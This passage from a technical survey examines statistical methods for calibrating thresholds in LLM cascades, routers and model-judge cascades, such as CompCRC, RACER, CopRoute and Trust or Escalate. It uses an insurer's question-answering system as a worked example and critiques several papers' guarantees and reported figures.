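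This test pools errors across the stages, so fewer errors at one stage can offset more at another, as in LEC's version for two models. If the three models together accept 880 of 1,000 questions, a vector of thresholds tested at the full δ of 10% can pass with 35 errors. Stage-by-stage calibration allows only 24.

The number of threshold vectors makes joint calibration difficult. With 20 thresholds per model, there are 400 vectors for two models and 8,000 for three. For 8,000 vectors, Bonferroni's correction would require each p-value to be below about 0.00001. Fixed sequence testing requires an order, and vectors have no obvious one, because a vector with a strict first threshold and a lax second one may be safer or riskier than the reverse.

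Angelopoulos and colleagues learn the testing order from a separate part of the labelled data. They call this method *split fixed sequence testing* and developed it for controlling several error rates at once. On the first part of the data, they compute every vector's p-values. For each of a series of levels from 0 to 1, they pick the vector whose p-values all lie closest to that level. They then test these vectors in this order on the second part and stop at the first failure.

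When the insurer has only one error rate to control, it can adapt this method to account for cost. It keeps the cheapest vector at each p-value level and tests these vectors from the smallest p-value to the largest. It can use the first part of the data however it likes, since the certificate is valid for any order. After testing, it picks the cheapest certified vector.

Splitting the data leaves fewer questions for testing, but the test can still allow a higher error rate than stage-by-stage calibration does. Suppose the insurer uses 300 of its 1,000 questions to find the order and the other 700 to test. A threshold vector that accepts answers to 88% of the 700 has 616 accepted answers and can pass with 23 errors, or 3.7%. Stage-by-stage calibration allows 24 errors among 880 accepted answers, or only 2.7%.

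An insurer can require every stage to meet α if it doesn't want good stages to make up for a bad one. It computes a p-value for each stage at a given vector and uses the largest. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this maximum is a valid p-value, so δ doesn't have to be divided among the stages. For a vector that accepts 600, 200 and 80 answers, the limits are 22, 5 and 1 errors, compared with 20, 4 and 0 in the table above.

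The method needs more marking if there are no reference answers. Which model's answer the pipeline returns depends on the threshold vector, so staff may have to mark up to three answers per question.

### CompCRC and a budget for every stage

CompCRC, Sun and colleagues' method, limits error contributions instead of accepted-error rates. Each query ends at one stage at most, so the contributions add up exactly to the share of all queries on which the cascade accepts a wrong answer. The user can therefore divide a total budget α into stage budgets α₁ to α_K and check each stage against its own budget.

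The method uses separate labelled data for each step. In the experiments, each benchmark had 255 questions for constructing candidates, 1,000 for choosing among them, and 318, 318 and 384 for certifying the three stages.

1. Eight rules divide the budget in different ways, for example by giving more to cheap stages or to stages that few queries reach. For each rule, a search on the construction data finds the cheapest thresholds that keep every stage within its budget. They must also match the accuracy of a plain routing baseline and cost at most 1.5 times as much.
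2. On the selection data, the user picks the candidate with the lowest cost per unit of accuracy, and then freezes its budgets and thresholds.
3. The user runs the frozen cascade on each stage's certification data. A stage that accepts m wrong answers among n questions passes if (m + 1)/(n + 1) is at most its budget.
4. If every stage passes, the cascade goes into use. If any stage fails, a fallback policy chosen beforehand replaces the whole cascade.

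The third step uses the formula of conformal risk control, but the proof doesn't require a loss that falls as the threshold rises, because the thresholds are already fixed. The proof pools a stage's n certification questions with one future question. If the stage passes certification on any n of these n + 1 questions, the whole pool contains at most (n + 1)α_k accepted errors. By exchangeability, the probability that the stage passes and then accepts a wrong answer to the future question is at most α_k. These probabilities sum to at most α over the stages.

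The guarantee limits the probability, averaged over certification sets, that a cascade passes certification and then makes an error. A cascade that fails certification counts as making no errors. Suppose a stage has a budget of 26.3% and a true contribution of 30%. With 318 certification questions, it passes about 6% of the time, which is rare enough to keep the average within the limit. When it does pass, the operator has a stage that still contributes 30%, more than its budget.

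Sun and colleagues tested a cascade of Llama-3.2-3B, GLM-4-9B and Qwen3-14B on 300 questions each from MMLU (exam questions), GSM8K (school mathematics) and HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues). They compared it with Global-CRC, which certifies only the total. The table gives results at a budget of 45%, with cost relative to the routing baseline.

| Benchmark | Accepted errors, CompCRC | Accuracy and cost, CompCRC | Accuracy and cost, Global-CRC | Accuracy and cost, GLM-4-9B alone |
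|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 16.7% | 83.3%, 1.29 | 82.0%, 1.20 | 85.0%, 1.10 |
| GSM8K | 23.7% | 75.3%, 1.11 | 74.7%, 1.12 | 86.7%, 1.05 |
| HellaSwag | 35.0% | 65.0%, 1.11 | 63.0%, 1.59 | 69.3%, 1.07 |

CompCRC answered only two to six more questions correctly out of 300 than Global-CRC. Its 30% saving on HellaSwag is substantial. But the middle model alone was both cheaper and more accurate than CompCRC on all three benchmarks, which makes it a better choice than this cascade.

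A budget of 45% is very loose. On MMLU, the smallest model gets 25.3% of questions wrong when it answers all of them, so a user could stay below 45% without a cascade. Sun and colleagues report this budget because both methods pass on all three benchmarks at that level. The smallest budgets at which CompCRC passed were 35% on MMLU, 30% on GSM8K and 40% on HellaSwag. Its guarantee doesn't cover a user who tries several budgets and keeps the smallest one that passes. It is hard to tell from these results whether the method would work at the 5% or 10% that an insurer might want.

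On MMLU, the three stages' contributions add up to about 40% of all queries on the certification sets, but the same frozen cascade accepted wrong answers to only 16.7% of queries on the test set. The samples are too large for chance to explain this gap, so either the certification and test sets contain different mixes of questions or one of the figures is wrong. On the other two benchmarks, the figures agree to within about three percentage points.

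Stage budgets help an engineer see which threshold to tighten, but they can also reject a cascade that would be usable to an operator who only needs to meet the total budget. On GSM8K at a total budget of 25%, the corrected contributions added up to only 18.2%, but the cascade failed because Qwen3-14B had 11 accepted errors among 384 questions when its budget allowed 10. A pooled test would let unused budget at one stage cover the excess at another.

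Compared with an equal split, giving the cheap stages more of the budget cut cost by 13% to 33% and lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 3 percentage points.

### Accepting only when one answer remains

Conformal Cascade, by Dou and colleagues, replaces the confidence threshold with a set of plausible answers. Each stage draws 16 answers to a multiple-choice question from its model. An option's score is one minus its share of the draws, so frequent answers score low. If A appears ten times, B four times, and C and D once each, their scores are 0.375, 0.75, 0.94 and 0.94.

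The user sets the cut-off so that at least a share 1 − α of the correct options in the calibration set score at or below it, with a small correction for sample size. The set for a new question contains every option that scores at or below the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, only A remains and the stage accepts it, but with 0.8, both A and B remain and the question goes to the next model. A smaller α raises the cut-off and makes the sets larger, although the paper's worked example mistakenly reverses this relationship.

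A stage can accept a wrong answer only if the correct one is missing from its prediction set. Conformal prediction keeps the chance of a missing correct answer at or below α for each stage, averaged over calibration sets, so the chance that any of K stages accepts a wrong answer is at most Kα. To keep this total at or below 10% with two stages, the user sets α to 5%. The user calibrates each stage on all questions, including those an earlier stage would have accepted, which avoids the reuse problem of stage-by-stage calibration.

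Dou and colleagues also give a tighter bound of α. It assumes that the sets are as reliable on the questions that stop at a given stage as they are overall, which conformal prediction doesn't ensure. In their tests with two stages and α at 10%, the final set missed the correct answer on more than 12% of questions in seven of 72 combinations of model family and benchmark. The highest rate was 13.8%, still below the looser bound of 20% for two stages. A user who needs a guarantee of α without this assumption can get it by dividing α by the number of stages and using the result at each stage.

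The bound applies to the error contribution, so it allows a high accepted-error rate when the cascade accepts few questions.

The method can also become useless while still meeting its guarantee. If, for more than a share α of calibration questions, none of the 16 draws gives the correct option, the cut-off rises to 1, every set contains every option, and the stage never accepts. This evidently happened with the two Llama models on MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question. At α = 10%, the final set always contained the correct answer, but the cascade still had to return an answer, and about 44% of the answers were wrong.

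Dou and colleagues report higher accuracy than simpler cascades in 49 of the 72 combinations, but they used the test data to choose the best settings for both their method and the simpler cascades. At their price ratio of 2.7, the small Llama model accepted too few questions to save money on half of the 18 benchmarks. Drawing 16 samples per stage is also expensive. When Sun and colleagues ran a three-stage version on their MMLU questions, it reached 85.0% accuracy at almost 18 times the cost of CompCRC, while GLM-4-9B alone was equally accurate with one call per question.

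The insurer's questions have no fixed list of answers, so the insurer would first have to group drafts that mean the same thing. Dou and colleagues leave that step to future work.

### What happens after the last threshold

Suppose the insurer's three models accept 880 of 1,000 questions with an accepted-error rate of at most 5%, so at most 44 of the accepted answers are wrong. The other 120 questions have gone through all three models without an accepted answer, and the insurer has to decide what to do with them.

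If the cascade abstains, policyholders receive 880 answers and the guarantee covers all of them. The cost is 120 people without an answer.

If the questions go to clerks, the guarantee covers only the models' answers. Clerks who get 10% of the 120 wrong add 12 errors and bring the total to as many as 56, or 5.6% of all questions. To bound this total, the insurer has to measure its clerks on the questions they receive, which are the hardest ones. If an expert rechecks a random sample of 60 of their answers and finds two errors, the upper bound on their error rate is 8.6% at 90% confidence. The whole system's error rate is then at most 4.4% + 0.12 × 8.6%, or about 5.4%. The probability that this combined bound fails is at most the sum of the two bounds' failure probabilities.

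If the cascade returns its best guess instead, the only bound on the whole system's error rate comes from assuming that every guess is wrong, which gives 4.4% + 12% = 16.4%. If half of the guesses were wrong, the error rate could be as high as 10.4%. On MMLU-Pro, the bound is 100% because the Llama cascade guessed on every question.

A low number of forced answers does not show that a cascade is safe either. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, the cascade forced an answer for only three of 300 questions on GSM8K and for none on the other benchmarks. The thresholds were so lax that the models accepted nearly every answer, so almost all errors counted against the 45% budget.

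An insurer that must answer every question can include the guesses in the guarantee by setting the last model's threshold to zero. Every answer then counts as accepted, and the binomial test covers the error rate of the whole system. The two-model cascade described at the start made 130 errors on 1,000 questions, so it could not pass with a target error rate of 5% or 10%. With δ at 10%, the lowest target it could meet is about 14.5%.

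## Routing before any answer, and limits on how often to escalate

In a cascade, the insurer pays for the small model on every question, including those it then escalates. A *gate* avoids this cost by choosing a model from the question alone, before any model has answered. The small model's price c₁ then applies only to the share p of questions sent to it, so the cost per question falls from c₁ + c₂(1 − p), the earlier break-even formula, to c₁p + c₂(1 − p), plus the usually tiny cost of running the gate. Bouchard found that a lightweight router of this kind beat the best cascade on four of five datasets, and he suggests that cascades do worse because they pay for the small model before escalating.

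The tests for a threshold also apply to a gate. The gate gives each question a score, and the insurer counts how many of the questions scoring above a threshold should not have gone to the small model.

### A gate that limits unsafe questions

Uddin and Bauer (2026), in *Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, built such a gate from a text-embedding model, which turns each question into 768 numbers, and a logistic regression on those numbers. They call a question *unsafe* if the small model gets it wrong and the large model gets it right. All others count as safe, including those both models get wrong. To label its calibration set this way, the insurer has to run both models, but staff need to grade the large model's answer only where the small model was wrong.

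The intended guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a share α of the questions sent to the cheap model are unsafe. The system's error rate would then exceed that of always using the expensive model by at most α times the share of questions sent to the cheap model. The guarantee doesn't cover questions that both models get wrong. If 10% of the questions sent to the cheap model are unsafe and both models fail on another 12%, users get wrong answers to 22% of them.

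Uddin and Bauer tested the gate on stored answers from Mixtral-8x7B ($0.0013 per question) and GPT-4 ($0.0319 per question). They set δ at 10% and compared a threshold based on the Clopper-Pearson bound with one chosen from observed rates alone.

| Questions and target | Threshold | Sent to Mixtral | Unsafe among those | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 30% | Clopper-Pearson | 36.7% | 28.0% | 35% |
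| GSM8K, 30% | Observed rate | 59.6% | 31.7% | 58% |
| MMLU, 20% | Clopper-Pearson | 90.3% | 19.1% | 87% |
| MMLU, 20% | Observed rate | 92.6% | 19.6% | 90% |

These targets are loose. If Mixtral had answered everything, 21.6% of the MMLU questions would have been unsafe, so little filtering was needed to meet them. Even at the Clopper-Pearson threshold, Mixtral gave wrong answers to about 17% of all MMLU questions that GPT-4 would have gotten right. The results also come from a single split of the data. The observed-rate threshold missed its GSM8K target by 1.7 points, which is about one standard error for the roughly 670 test questions it sent to Mixtral.

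Whether a gate can meet a target depends on the share of safe questions, π. The gate must send safe questions to the cheap model at least C times as often as unsafe ones, where

C = (1 − π)(1 − α) / (πα).

For Mixtral on MMLU, C is 1.1 at a 20% target but 5.2 at a 5% target. Uddin and Bauer think a logistic gate typically cannot reach a value above 2. To keep C at or below 2 with a 5% target, the insurer would need a small model that is safe on at least 90.5% of questions.

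A gate also has less information than a cascade, because it can't use the small model's answer. With these two models, skipping that answer saves too little money to justify losing the information. Running Mixtral first on every GSM8K question would have added about $0.0008 per question, less than 3% of GPT-4's price. The saving matters more when the two models' prices are closer.

### A search that skips over failures

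Uddin and Bauer start their threshold search at the lax end and keep the first threshold that passes. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, an earlier paper on the same kind of gate for tabular data, describes this search as fixed sequence testing. But the search continues after a failure, where fixed sequence testing would stop, so any of the bad thresholds could pass, as under COIN's practical instructions.

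Suppose δ is 10% and three thresholds accept 45, 77 and 105 calibration questions, each with a true unsafe rate just above a 5% target. The risk of approving one of them is nearly 18%, the same as for the insurer's repeated tests on a growing sample. Uddin and Bauer acknowledge that their search relies on the unsafe rate falling as the threshold rises, which they observed in more than 99% of steps. Even a consistent fall wouldn't be enough, because the rate could drop slightly from each of these thresholds to the next and still exceed 5% at all three. The insurer should instead start with the strictest threshold and move toward laxer ones.

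The tabular experiments don't show how much harm the search does. They covered 35 datasets with six definitions of "unsafe", or 210 settings. With a 10% target and δ at 10%, the gate sent questions to the cheap model in 34 settings and exceeded the target in 7 of them, or 21%. But a gate that sends nothing to the cheap model also satisfies the guarantee, so the failure rate to compare with δ is 7 out of 210, or 3%. Each test set had just 300 examples, so some of the seven misses may be noise.

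The same experiments also tested a design that predicts how much worse the cheap model will do and adds a conformal margin to the prediction. The margin is valid on average over all inputs, but the system uses the cheap model only where the predicted gap is small, and these are often the inputs where the prediction is too low. At a 20% target, this design exceeded the limit in 56% of the settings where it used the cheap model. A more flexible predictor raised the figure to 72%.

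### Choosing a set of models

Some routers call several models and combine their answers. *RACER* (Hao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) starts with any router that scores each model for a given question. It calls every model that scores well enough, using the conformal risk control formula to set the cut-off. The guarantee therefore holds on average, and an error means that none of the called models is correct.

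To handle questions that every available model gets wrong, RACER adds an imaginary *null model*, which counts as correct exactly when all the real models fail. Its score is one minus the highest score of any real model. The system abstains only if the set contains no real model. If the set contains the null model and two real ones, the system ignores the null model and returns an answer from the other two. When all the real models are wrong, this set still satisfies the guarantee because it contains the null model, but the user gets a wrong answer.

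A vote can also give a wrong answer when the set does contain a correct model. On the Chinese exam benchmark CMMLU, with seven open models, RACER kept the measured risk within its 10% target. But the highest final accuracy Hao and colleagues report for it there is 50.7%, slightly below the 51.2% of Llama-3-8B alone. Averaged over four benchmarks, RACER's accuracy was up to 62.1%, compared with 60.9% for the best router without it.

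*CopRoute* (Kasa, Kasa and Gupta, 2026) limits the chance that every called model is wrong, and gives no credit for abstaining. It chooses models partly by how often they fail together. Suppose model A answers 700 of 1,000 development questions correctly, B answers 680 and C answers 500. Of the 300 questions that A misses, B gets 20 right and C gets 150 right. CopRoute orders the models A, C, B because C answers more of the questions that A misses than B does, despite being weaker overall.

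For each new question, CopRoute calls models in this order until the estimated chance that at least one of them is right exceeds a cut-off. If the router gives A an 80% chance and C a 50% chance, the estimate is 80% after A and 90% after C, treating their failures as independent. With a cut-off of 85%, the system calls A and C but not B. CopRoute uses a separate calibration set to find the lowest cut-off that meets the target, again with the conformal risk control formula. If failures aren't independent, the system may call too many models, but the guarantee still holds. Kasa and colleagues also tried correcting the estimate for joint failures, but this changed nothing in 12 of 20 comparisons, so they left the correction out of their default method.

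If the whole pool fails too often, no cut-off can pass. With 1,000 calibration questions and a 5% target, the whole pool may fail on at most 49 questions. Within that constraint, CopRoute needed the fewest calls on nine of ten datasets at a 5% target and on eight at 10%, compared with RACER and two other routers. On the reasoning benchmark MuSR, with a pool of 100 models and a 10% target, it called 12.7 models per question, while RACER called at least 44.6.

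CopRoute reduced the number of calls, but it still cost more and was less accurate than the best single model on MMLU. At a 10% target, it reached 81.0% accuracy for $1.90 per 1,000 questions, while the best single model reached 81.4% for $1.43. Tightening the target to 5% raised CopRoute's cost to $3.41 and lowered its accuracy to 80.4%, because the router had more wrong answers to choose from.

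| Method | Event it limits | Wrong answers it doesn't count |
|---|---|---|
| Query gate | The cheap model is wrong and the expensive one right, among questions sent to the cheap model | Both models are wrong, or the expensive model errs on an escalated question |
| RACER | The set contains no correct model, counting the null model as correct if all real ones fail | The vote picks a wrong answer, or all models fail and the set includes the null model |
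| CopRoute | Every called model is wrong | The system picks a wrong answer although a called model was right |

A guarantee about a set of answers is most useful when something reliable chooses among them, such as a program that runs and checks proposed code. The insurer has no such checker, so it should bound the error of the answer it sends.

### Limiting errors and escalations together

Suppose the insurer's large-model contract or its clerks can handle at most 45% of questions, and it still wants an accepted-error rate of at most 5%. It can test a threshold against both limits by computing a p-value for each. The p-value for errors is the usual one. The p-value for escalations is the chance of seeing as few as it did, or fewer, if the true escalation rate were exactly 45%. As with separate limits for each stage, the insurer uses the larger p-value and doesn't have to divide δ. If the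 threshold breaks either limit, the p-value for that limit has at most a 10% chance of being 0.10 or less, so the larger of the two also has at most a 10% chance.

The table shows four thresholds on 1,000 marked questions.

| Threshold | Accepted | Errors | Escalated | p-value, errors | p-value, escalations | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 450 | 11 | 550 | below 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
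| 0.85 | 540 | 16 | 460 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.80 | 600 | 22 | 400 | 0.08 | below 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 0.75 | 660 | 33 | 340 | 0.55 | below 0.01 | 0.55 |

With δ at 10%, only 0.80 meets both limits. A search from strict to lax would stop at 0.90 because of too many escalations, and a search from lax to strict would stop at 0.75 because of too many errors. Bonferroni's correction would require a p-value of 0.025 or less, and no threshold would pass. The insurer therefore has to start testing in the middle, at the threshold that looks best on separate data. It can also estimate the escalation rate very precisely from a large log of unmarked questions before it fixes the order, because counting escalations requires no marks.

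If the escalation limit were 35%, none of the four would pass. More marks might help if 0.75 did meet both limits, but no score can meet some pairs of limits. With an escalation limit of β and an error limit of α, the small model must keep at least 1 − β of the questions and get at least 1 − α of those right, so it must be able to answer at least (1 − β)(1 − α) of all questions correctly. For limits of 10% on escalation and 5% on errors, that is 85.5%. A small model that gets only 80% right can't meet both, however well its score separates right answers from wrong ones.

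### Guaranteeing one limit and optimising the other

*Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that monitors the inputs to a language model. A classifier that needs little compute labels every input as high-stakes or not, and a threshold determines which inputs also go to a larger model, the expert. The user can cap either the share of expert calls or the errors, but not both at once. The method certifies that cap and minimises the other quantity.

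Pona and colleagues use binomial p-values and fixed sequence testing. They first use separate labelled data to discard any threshold that another one beats on both errors and calls. For a cap on calls, they test the remaining thresholds from fewest calls to most. For a cap on errors, they test them in order of observed error on the separate data, because calling the expert more often doesn't always reduce errors. The system can always meet a cap on calls by never calling the expert, but a cap on errors may be impossible to meet, in which case the procedure returns no threshold.

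When calibration was repeated on 500 random splits with a 30% cap on calls and δ at 10%, the thresholds exceeded the cap in 3.0% of splits with a strong expert and 4.0% with a weak one. Without the step that discards inferior thresholds, the rates were 8.6% and 6.6%.

The table shows what happened when they required at least 80% accuracy instead, with the strong expert.

| | Tested threshold | Untested threshold |
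|---|---|---|
| Splits that returned a threshold | 66.0% | 99.2% |
| Splits that missed the accuracy target | 5.6% | 43.6% |
| Average share of inputs sent to the expert | 45.2% | 20.8% |
| Average accuracy | 82.3% | 80.3% |

The test more than doubled the average number of expert calls and left a third of splits without a threshold. A user who needed 80% accuracy and could call the expert on at most 30% of inputs would probably be left without a threshold even more often, since the thresholds certified for accuracy resulted in expert calls on 45.2% of inputs on average.

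### A limit on the cost of each query

In *C3PO*, Valkanas, Pal and colleagues (2025) limit the chance that a query costs more than a set budget. They treat each model's cost as fixed, so a query's cost depends only on how many models in the cascade it uses. If the insurer sets the budget between the cost of the small model alone and the cost of both models, a query exceeds the budget exactly when it is escalated. The limit on overspending therefore also limits the escalation rate.

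The method needs no marked answers. For each combination of thresholds, it computes the cost of each of N calibration queries and sorts the costs from lowest to highest. To keep the chance of overspending at or below 10%, the cost at position 0.9(N + 1) (with the position rounded up) must be within the budget. Among the combinations that pass, the method picks the one whose answers most often match the strongest model's on separate data. It therefore doesn't limit how often answers are wrong. The cost guarantee holds on average.

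With two models, the cost check matches the formula for conformal risk control, and the guarantee still holds after the search because lowering the threshold can only reduce escalation. With more models, combinations of thresholds have no such order. The theorem treats the thresholds as fixed, but the algorithm checks every combination on the same calibration queries and keeps one that passed, a choice the conformal argument doesn't cover. A user could avoid the problem by choosing the thresholds on the separate data and using the calibration queries only to check the final choice.

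### Tuning for cost without an error guarantee

Many operators choose the cheapest threshold that reaches a desired accuracy on validation data. *UCCI* (Kotte, 2026) adds a step that converts the small model's score into an estimated probability of error. The score is based on the average gap between the probabilities of the two most likely next tokens. The conversion uses *isotonic regression*, which fits a curve that never falls as uncertainty rises.

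Kotte proves that a threshold is then the cheapest rule that uses only this score. The proof assumes that the large model costs more, that the estimated error probabilities are correct, and that the large model is equally accurate whichever queries it receives. The third assumption is the most doubtful, because questions hard for one model are often hard for the other. It held well in his test, where the large model's F1 score, a measure of extraction accuracy, was 0.928 on escalated queries and 0.932 on all queries.

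The test used 75,000 search queries from a photo management system, with models of 4 and 12 billion parameters. UCCI reached an F1 of 0.91 at a reported saving of 31% relative to the large model's cost (95% confidence interval 27% to 35%). The method does not bound the chance that accuracy on future queries falls below the target, because the threshold only had to reach the target on the validation data. With 15,000 validation queries, chance alone would rarely cause a large shortfall. For a plain error rate of 9%, the standard error with that many queries is about 0.2 percentage points, but for an insurer with 300 marked questions it would be 1.7 points.

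Converting the scores to probabilities makes the threshold easier to interpret but can't reduce cost at a given accuracy, because isotonic regression never reverses the order of two scores. Any threshold on the converted score therefore has an equivalent on the original one. Kotte's conformal baseline uses the same original score but costs 5% more at the same reported F1, so the difference must have another cause, such as rounding.

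The reported saving is also too high for a cascade. Kotte's cost formula counts only the large model's cost for an escalated query, although the small model has to run first to produce the score. With the small model's cost set to 1 and the large one's to 3.02, the reported average of 2.08 implies that UCCI escalated 53.5% of queries. Including the small model's cost for every query raises the average to 1 + 0.535 × 3.02, or about 2.6, and reduces the saving from 31% to 13%.

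## Cascades of model judges with guaranteed agreement with humans

Suppose the insurer has rewritten its assistant's prompt and wants to know whether policyholders would prefer the new answers to the old ones. Asking people to compare thousands of pairs of answers would be slow and expensive, so the insurer uses a language model, called a *judge*, to predict which answer in each pair people would choose. The judge's verdicts are useful only if they usually match people's, and a calibrated threshold can guarantee how often they do.

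The founding work on cascades of judges is *Trust or Escalate*, by Jung and colleagues. Several people compare the two answers in a pair, and the majority's choice counts as correct. The guarantee bounds the accepted-error rate, so a target error of 10% means a target agreement of 90%:

P(verdict matches the human majority | the cascade gives a verdict) ≥ 1 − α,

with probability at least 1 − δ over calibration sets.

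The *Cascaded Selective Evaluation* method gives each judge its own threshold using the stage-by-stage calibration described earlier. The judges were Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, which are now several generations old. Their coverage and costs are a poor guide to those of today's models, but the test works the same way with any judge.

### Averaging over simulated annotators

The simplest confidence score is the probability that the judge assigns to its own verdict. On AlpacaEval, a set of instructions for chat assistants, GPT-4-turbo matched people's choices 72.4% of the time. But the score's *calibration error*, the average gap between the confidence of a group of verdicts and the share of them that are right, was 0.217, or about 22 percentage points. Most of this gap came from overconfidence. Asking the model to state its confidence in words did no better.

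Jung and colleagues argue that a judge can be as accurate as one human annotator and still be bad at predicting whether most annotators will agree with it. Their *Simulated Annotators* score therefore imitates a group. The pipeline prompts the judge N times, each time with K examples of a different annotator's choices, and averages the probabilities:

c(x) = max over y of (1/N) Σ p(y | x, examples from annotator j), summed over j from 1 to N.

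Here x is the question with its two answers, and y is an answer the judge might choose. The verdict is the y with the highest average probability. If the judge assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4 to answer A under five prompts, the verdict is A with a confidence of 0.68.

The table shows the results for GPT-4-turbo with N and K both set to 5. "Ranking" is the chance that a randomly picked right verdict scores higher than a randomly picked wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. TL;DR is a collection of summaries of online posts.

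| Score | Calibration error, AlpacaEval | Ranking, AlpacaEval | Calibration error, TL;DR | Ranking, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the verdict | 0.217 | 0.642 | 0.196 | 0.731 |
| Confidence stated in words | 0.215 | 0.550 | 0.194 | 0.548 |
| Simulated Annotators, random labels | 0.113 | 0.705 | 0.079 | 0.734 |
| Simulated Annotators, majority labels | 0.106 | 0.718 | 0.062 | 0.755 |
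| Simulated Annotators, individual labels | 0.095 | 0.723 | 0.039 | 0.755 |

Most of the drop in calibration error must come from adding examples and averaging over several different prompts rather than, as the name suggests, from imitating particular people. For the row with random labels, Jung and colleagues kept the examples but replaced the annotators' choices with coin flips. This version still achieved about 85% of the drop on AlpacaEval and 75% on TL;DR. An insurer that has only one label per pair therefore loses little by using those labels.

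The weaker judges gained even more. Mistral-7B's calibration error on AlpacaEval fell from 0.374 to 0.075, and its ranking score rose from 0.457, worse than guessing, to 0.632. Jung and colleagues also tried scores that sample 20 written explanations per pair and measure how much they vary. With Mistral-7B, the best of these had a ranking score of 0.572 on AlpacaEval and 0.650 on TL;DR, compared with 0.632 and 0.654 for Simulated Annotators.

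### Why a poor score costs coverage

A poor score doesn't break the guarantee, because the test counts actual disagreements with people and never takes the score at face value.

The score determines how many pairs the cascade can judge. On ChatArena, a set of real conversations in which people compared two chatbots, GPT-4-turbo with five simulated annotators matched people on 78.5% of pairs. Suppose the target is 85% agreement. If the score were random, the judge would be right about 78.5% of the time at every threshold, and the test would almost never certify one. If the score ranked every right verdict above every wrong one, the judge could accept all the right verdicts and add wrong ones until they made up 15% of the accepted verdicts. It would then cover 78.5 / 85, or about 92%, of the pairs.

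Ranking matters more for coverage than calibration error does. If every confidence value were too high by the same amount, the calibrated threshold would rise by that amount and the judge would accept the same pairs. The improvement in ranking from 0.642 to 0.723 allows more verdicts, while the fall in calibration error from 0.217 to 0.095 makes the score easier to interpret.

### How often the cascade met its target

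Jung and colleagues repeated calibration on 1,000 random splits of each dataset, with δ set to 10%. They calibrated on 500 labelled pairs for TL;DR and ChatArena, and 392 for Auto-J, a smaller benchmark for testing judges. The table compares the cascade with GPT-4-turbo alone at an untested threshold. The TL;DR row is for the summary-judging experiment described in the opening section.

| Dataset and target agreement | Coverage, cascade | Splits that met the target, cascade | Coverage, untested GPT-4-turbo | Splits that met the target, untested GPT-4-turbo |
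|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| ChatArena, 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Auto-J, 80% | 42.6% | 90.2% | 42.9% | 56.5% |

The cascade's success rates were consistent with the chosen δ. Its misses on TL;DR were small, although the guarantee doesn't limit the size of a miss. At the 90% target, the worst of the 1,000 splits reached 88.6% agreement.

On TL;DR, the share of pairs the cascade judged fell from 96.0% at a 70% target for agreement with humans to 77.9% at 80%, 55.7% at 90% and 28.9% at 95%. Anyone who wants 95% agreement from similar judges would have to send about seven in ten pairs to people.

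The table can't show how much the test reduces coverage, because the tested cascade and the untested single judges probably used different confidence scores. With an untested threshold, Mistral-7B alone accepted 5.6% of TL;DR pairs and none on ChatArena. As the first judge in the tested cascade, it accepted about 16% and 15%. This can't happen with the same score, because any threshold that passes the test also meets the target on the calibration set, so the untested rule would choose a threshold at least that low. The single judges most likely used the plain probability of the verdict. If so, the cascade kept the same coverage despite the test partly because it used a better score.

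### What the verdicts cost

On ChatArena at an 80% target, the cascade with five simulated annotators judged 79.1% of pairs, and the two cheaper models gave 88.1% of those verdicts. GPT-4-turbo gave the rest and also evaluated every pair on which the cascade abstained, so it ran on about 30% of all pairs.

The next table gives costs relative to calling GPT-4-turbo once for every pair. All four cascades ran on ChatArena.

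| Cascade | Target | Coverage | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five simulated annotators | 85% | 63.2% | 2.85 |
| One simulated annotator | 85% | 60.9% | 0.655 |
| One simulated annotator | 80% | 77.6% | 0.215 |
| One simulated annotator, no GPT-4-turbo | 80% | 68.3% | 0.126 |

With five simulated annotators, the cascade costs 43% less than calling GPT-4-turbo five times per pair, but almost three times as much as calling it once. The four extra prompts add only 2.3 percentage points of coverage. The insurer should start with one prompt and add more only if the human time they save is worth more than they cost.

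The figure of 0.215 looks too low. That cascade abstained on 22.4% of pairs, all of which had gone through GPT-4-turbo. Judging those pairs alone should cost at least 0.224, unless they were shorter than average. Adding the pairs that GPT-4-turbo accepted would bring the total to roughly 0.3. The figure of 0.126 doesn't have this problem, because that cascade uses Mixtral-8×7B, another open model, in place of GPT-4-turbo.

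These figures exclude the cost of having people judge the remaining pairs. Jung and colleagues paid their annotators $15 an hour. At that rate, if three people each spend two minutes on a pair, a human majority verdict costs $1.50. For every 1,000 pairs, the 80% cascade with GPT-4-turbo would leave 224 for people to judge, at a cost of $336, while the one without it would leave 317, at a cost of $476. The cascade without GPT-4-turbo saves money only if the insurer can do without verdicts on the remaining pairs, or if GPT-4-turbo costs more than human judges do.

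### Asking in both orders

Judges often favour whichever answer comes first. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) corrects for this by calling the judge twice, with the answers swapped the second time, and averaging the two probabilities for the same answer. If the judge gives answer A a probability of 0.95 when it comes first and 0.35 when it comes second, the average is 0.65, which shows that the judge was uncertain. The method then converts the average into entropy, a measure of uncertainty. This doesn't change which pairs a threshold accepts, because entropy always falls as the average moves away from 0.5.

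Badshah and colleagues compared this two-order score with Simulated Annotators on three benchmarks, using Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. The two-order score ranked verdicts better in all six comparisons. With the 14-billion-parameter model on MT-Bench, for example, it scored 0.777 for ranking, while Simulated Annotators scored 0.600. Simulated Annotators also ranked verdicts worse than the plain probability of the verdict in all six comparisons, which reverses the earlier finding.

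One reason may be that Badshah and colleagues describe Simulated Annotators as the share of five votes that agree, whereas the original formula averages probabilities. Five votes between two answers can give only three values, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, so many right and wrong verdicts get the same score. The comparison is therefore unfair to the original score. It is still a reason to try the two-order score first, because that score needs only two calls and no examples.

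SCOPE's guarantee is weaker than its score. The guarantee bounds the accepted-error rate only on average, and SCOPE uses the same rule as LEC, so the counterexample to LEC's finite-sample guarantee also applies to SCOPE.

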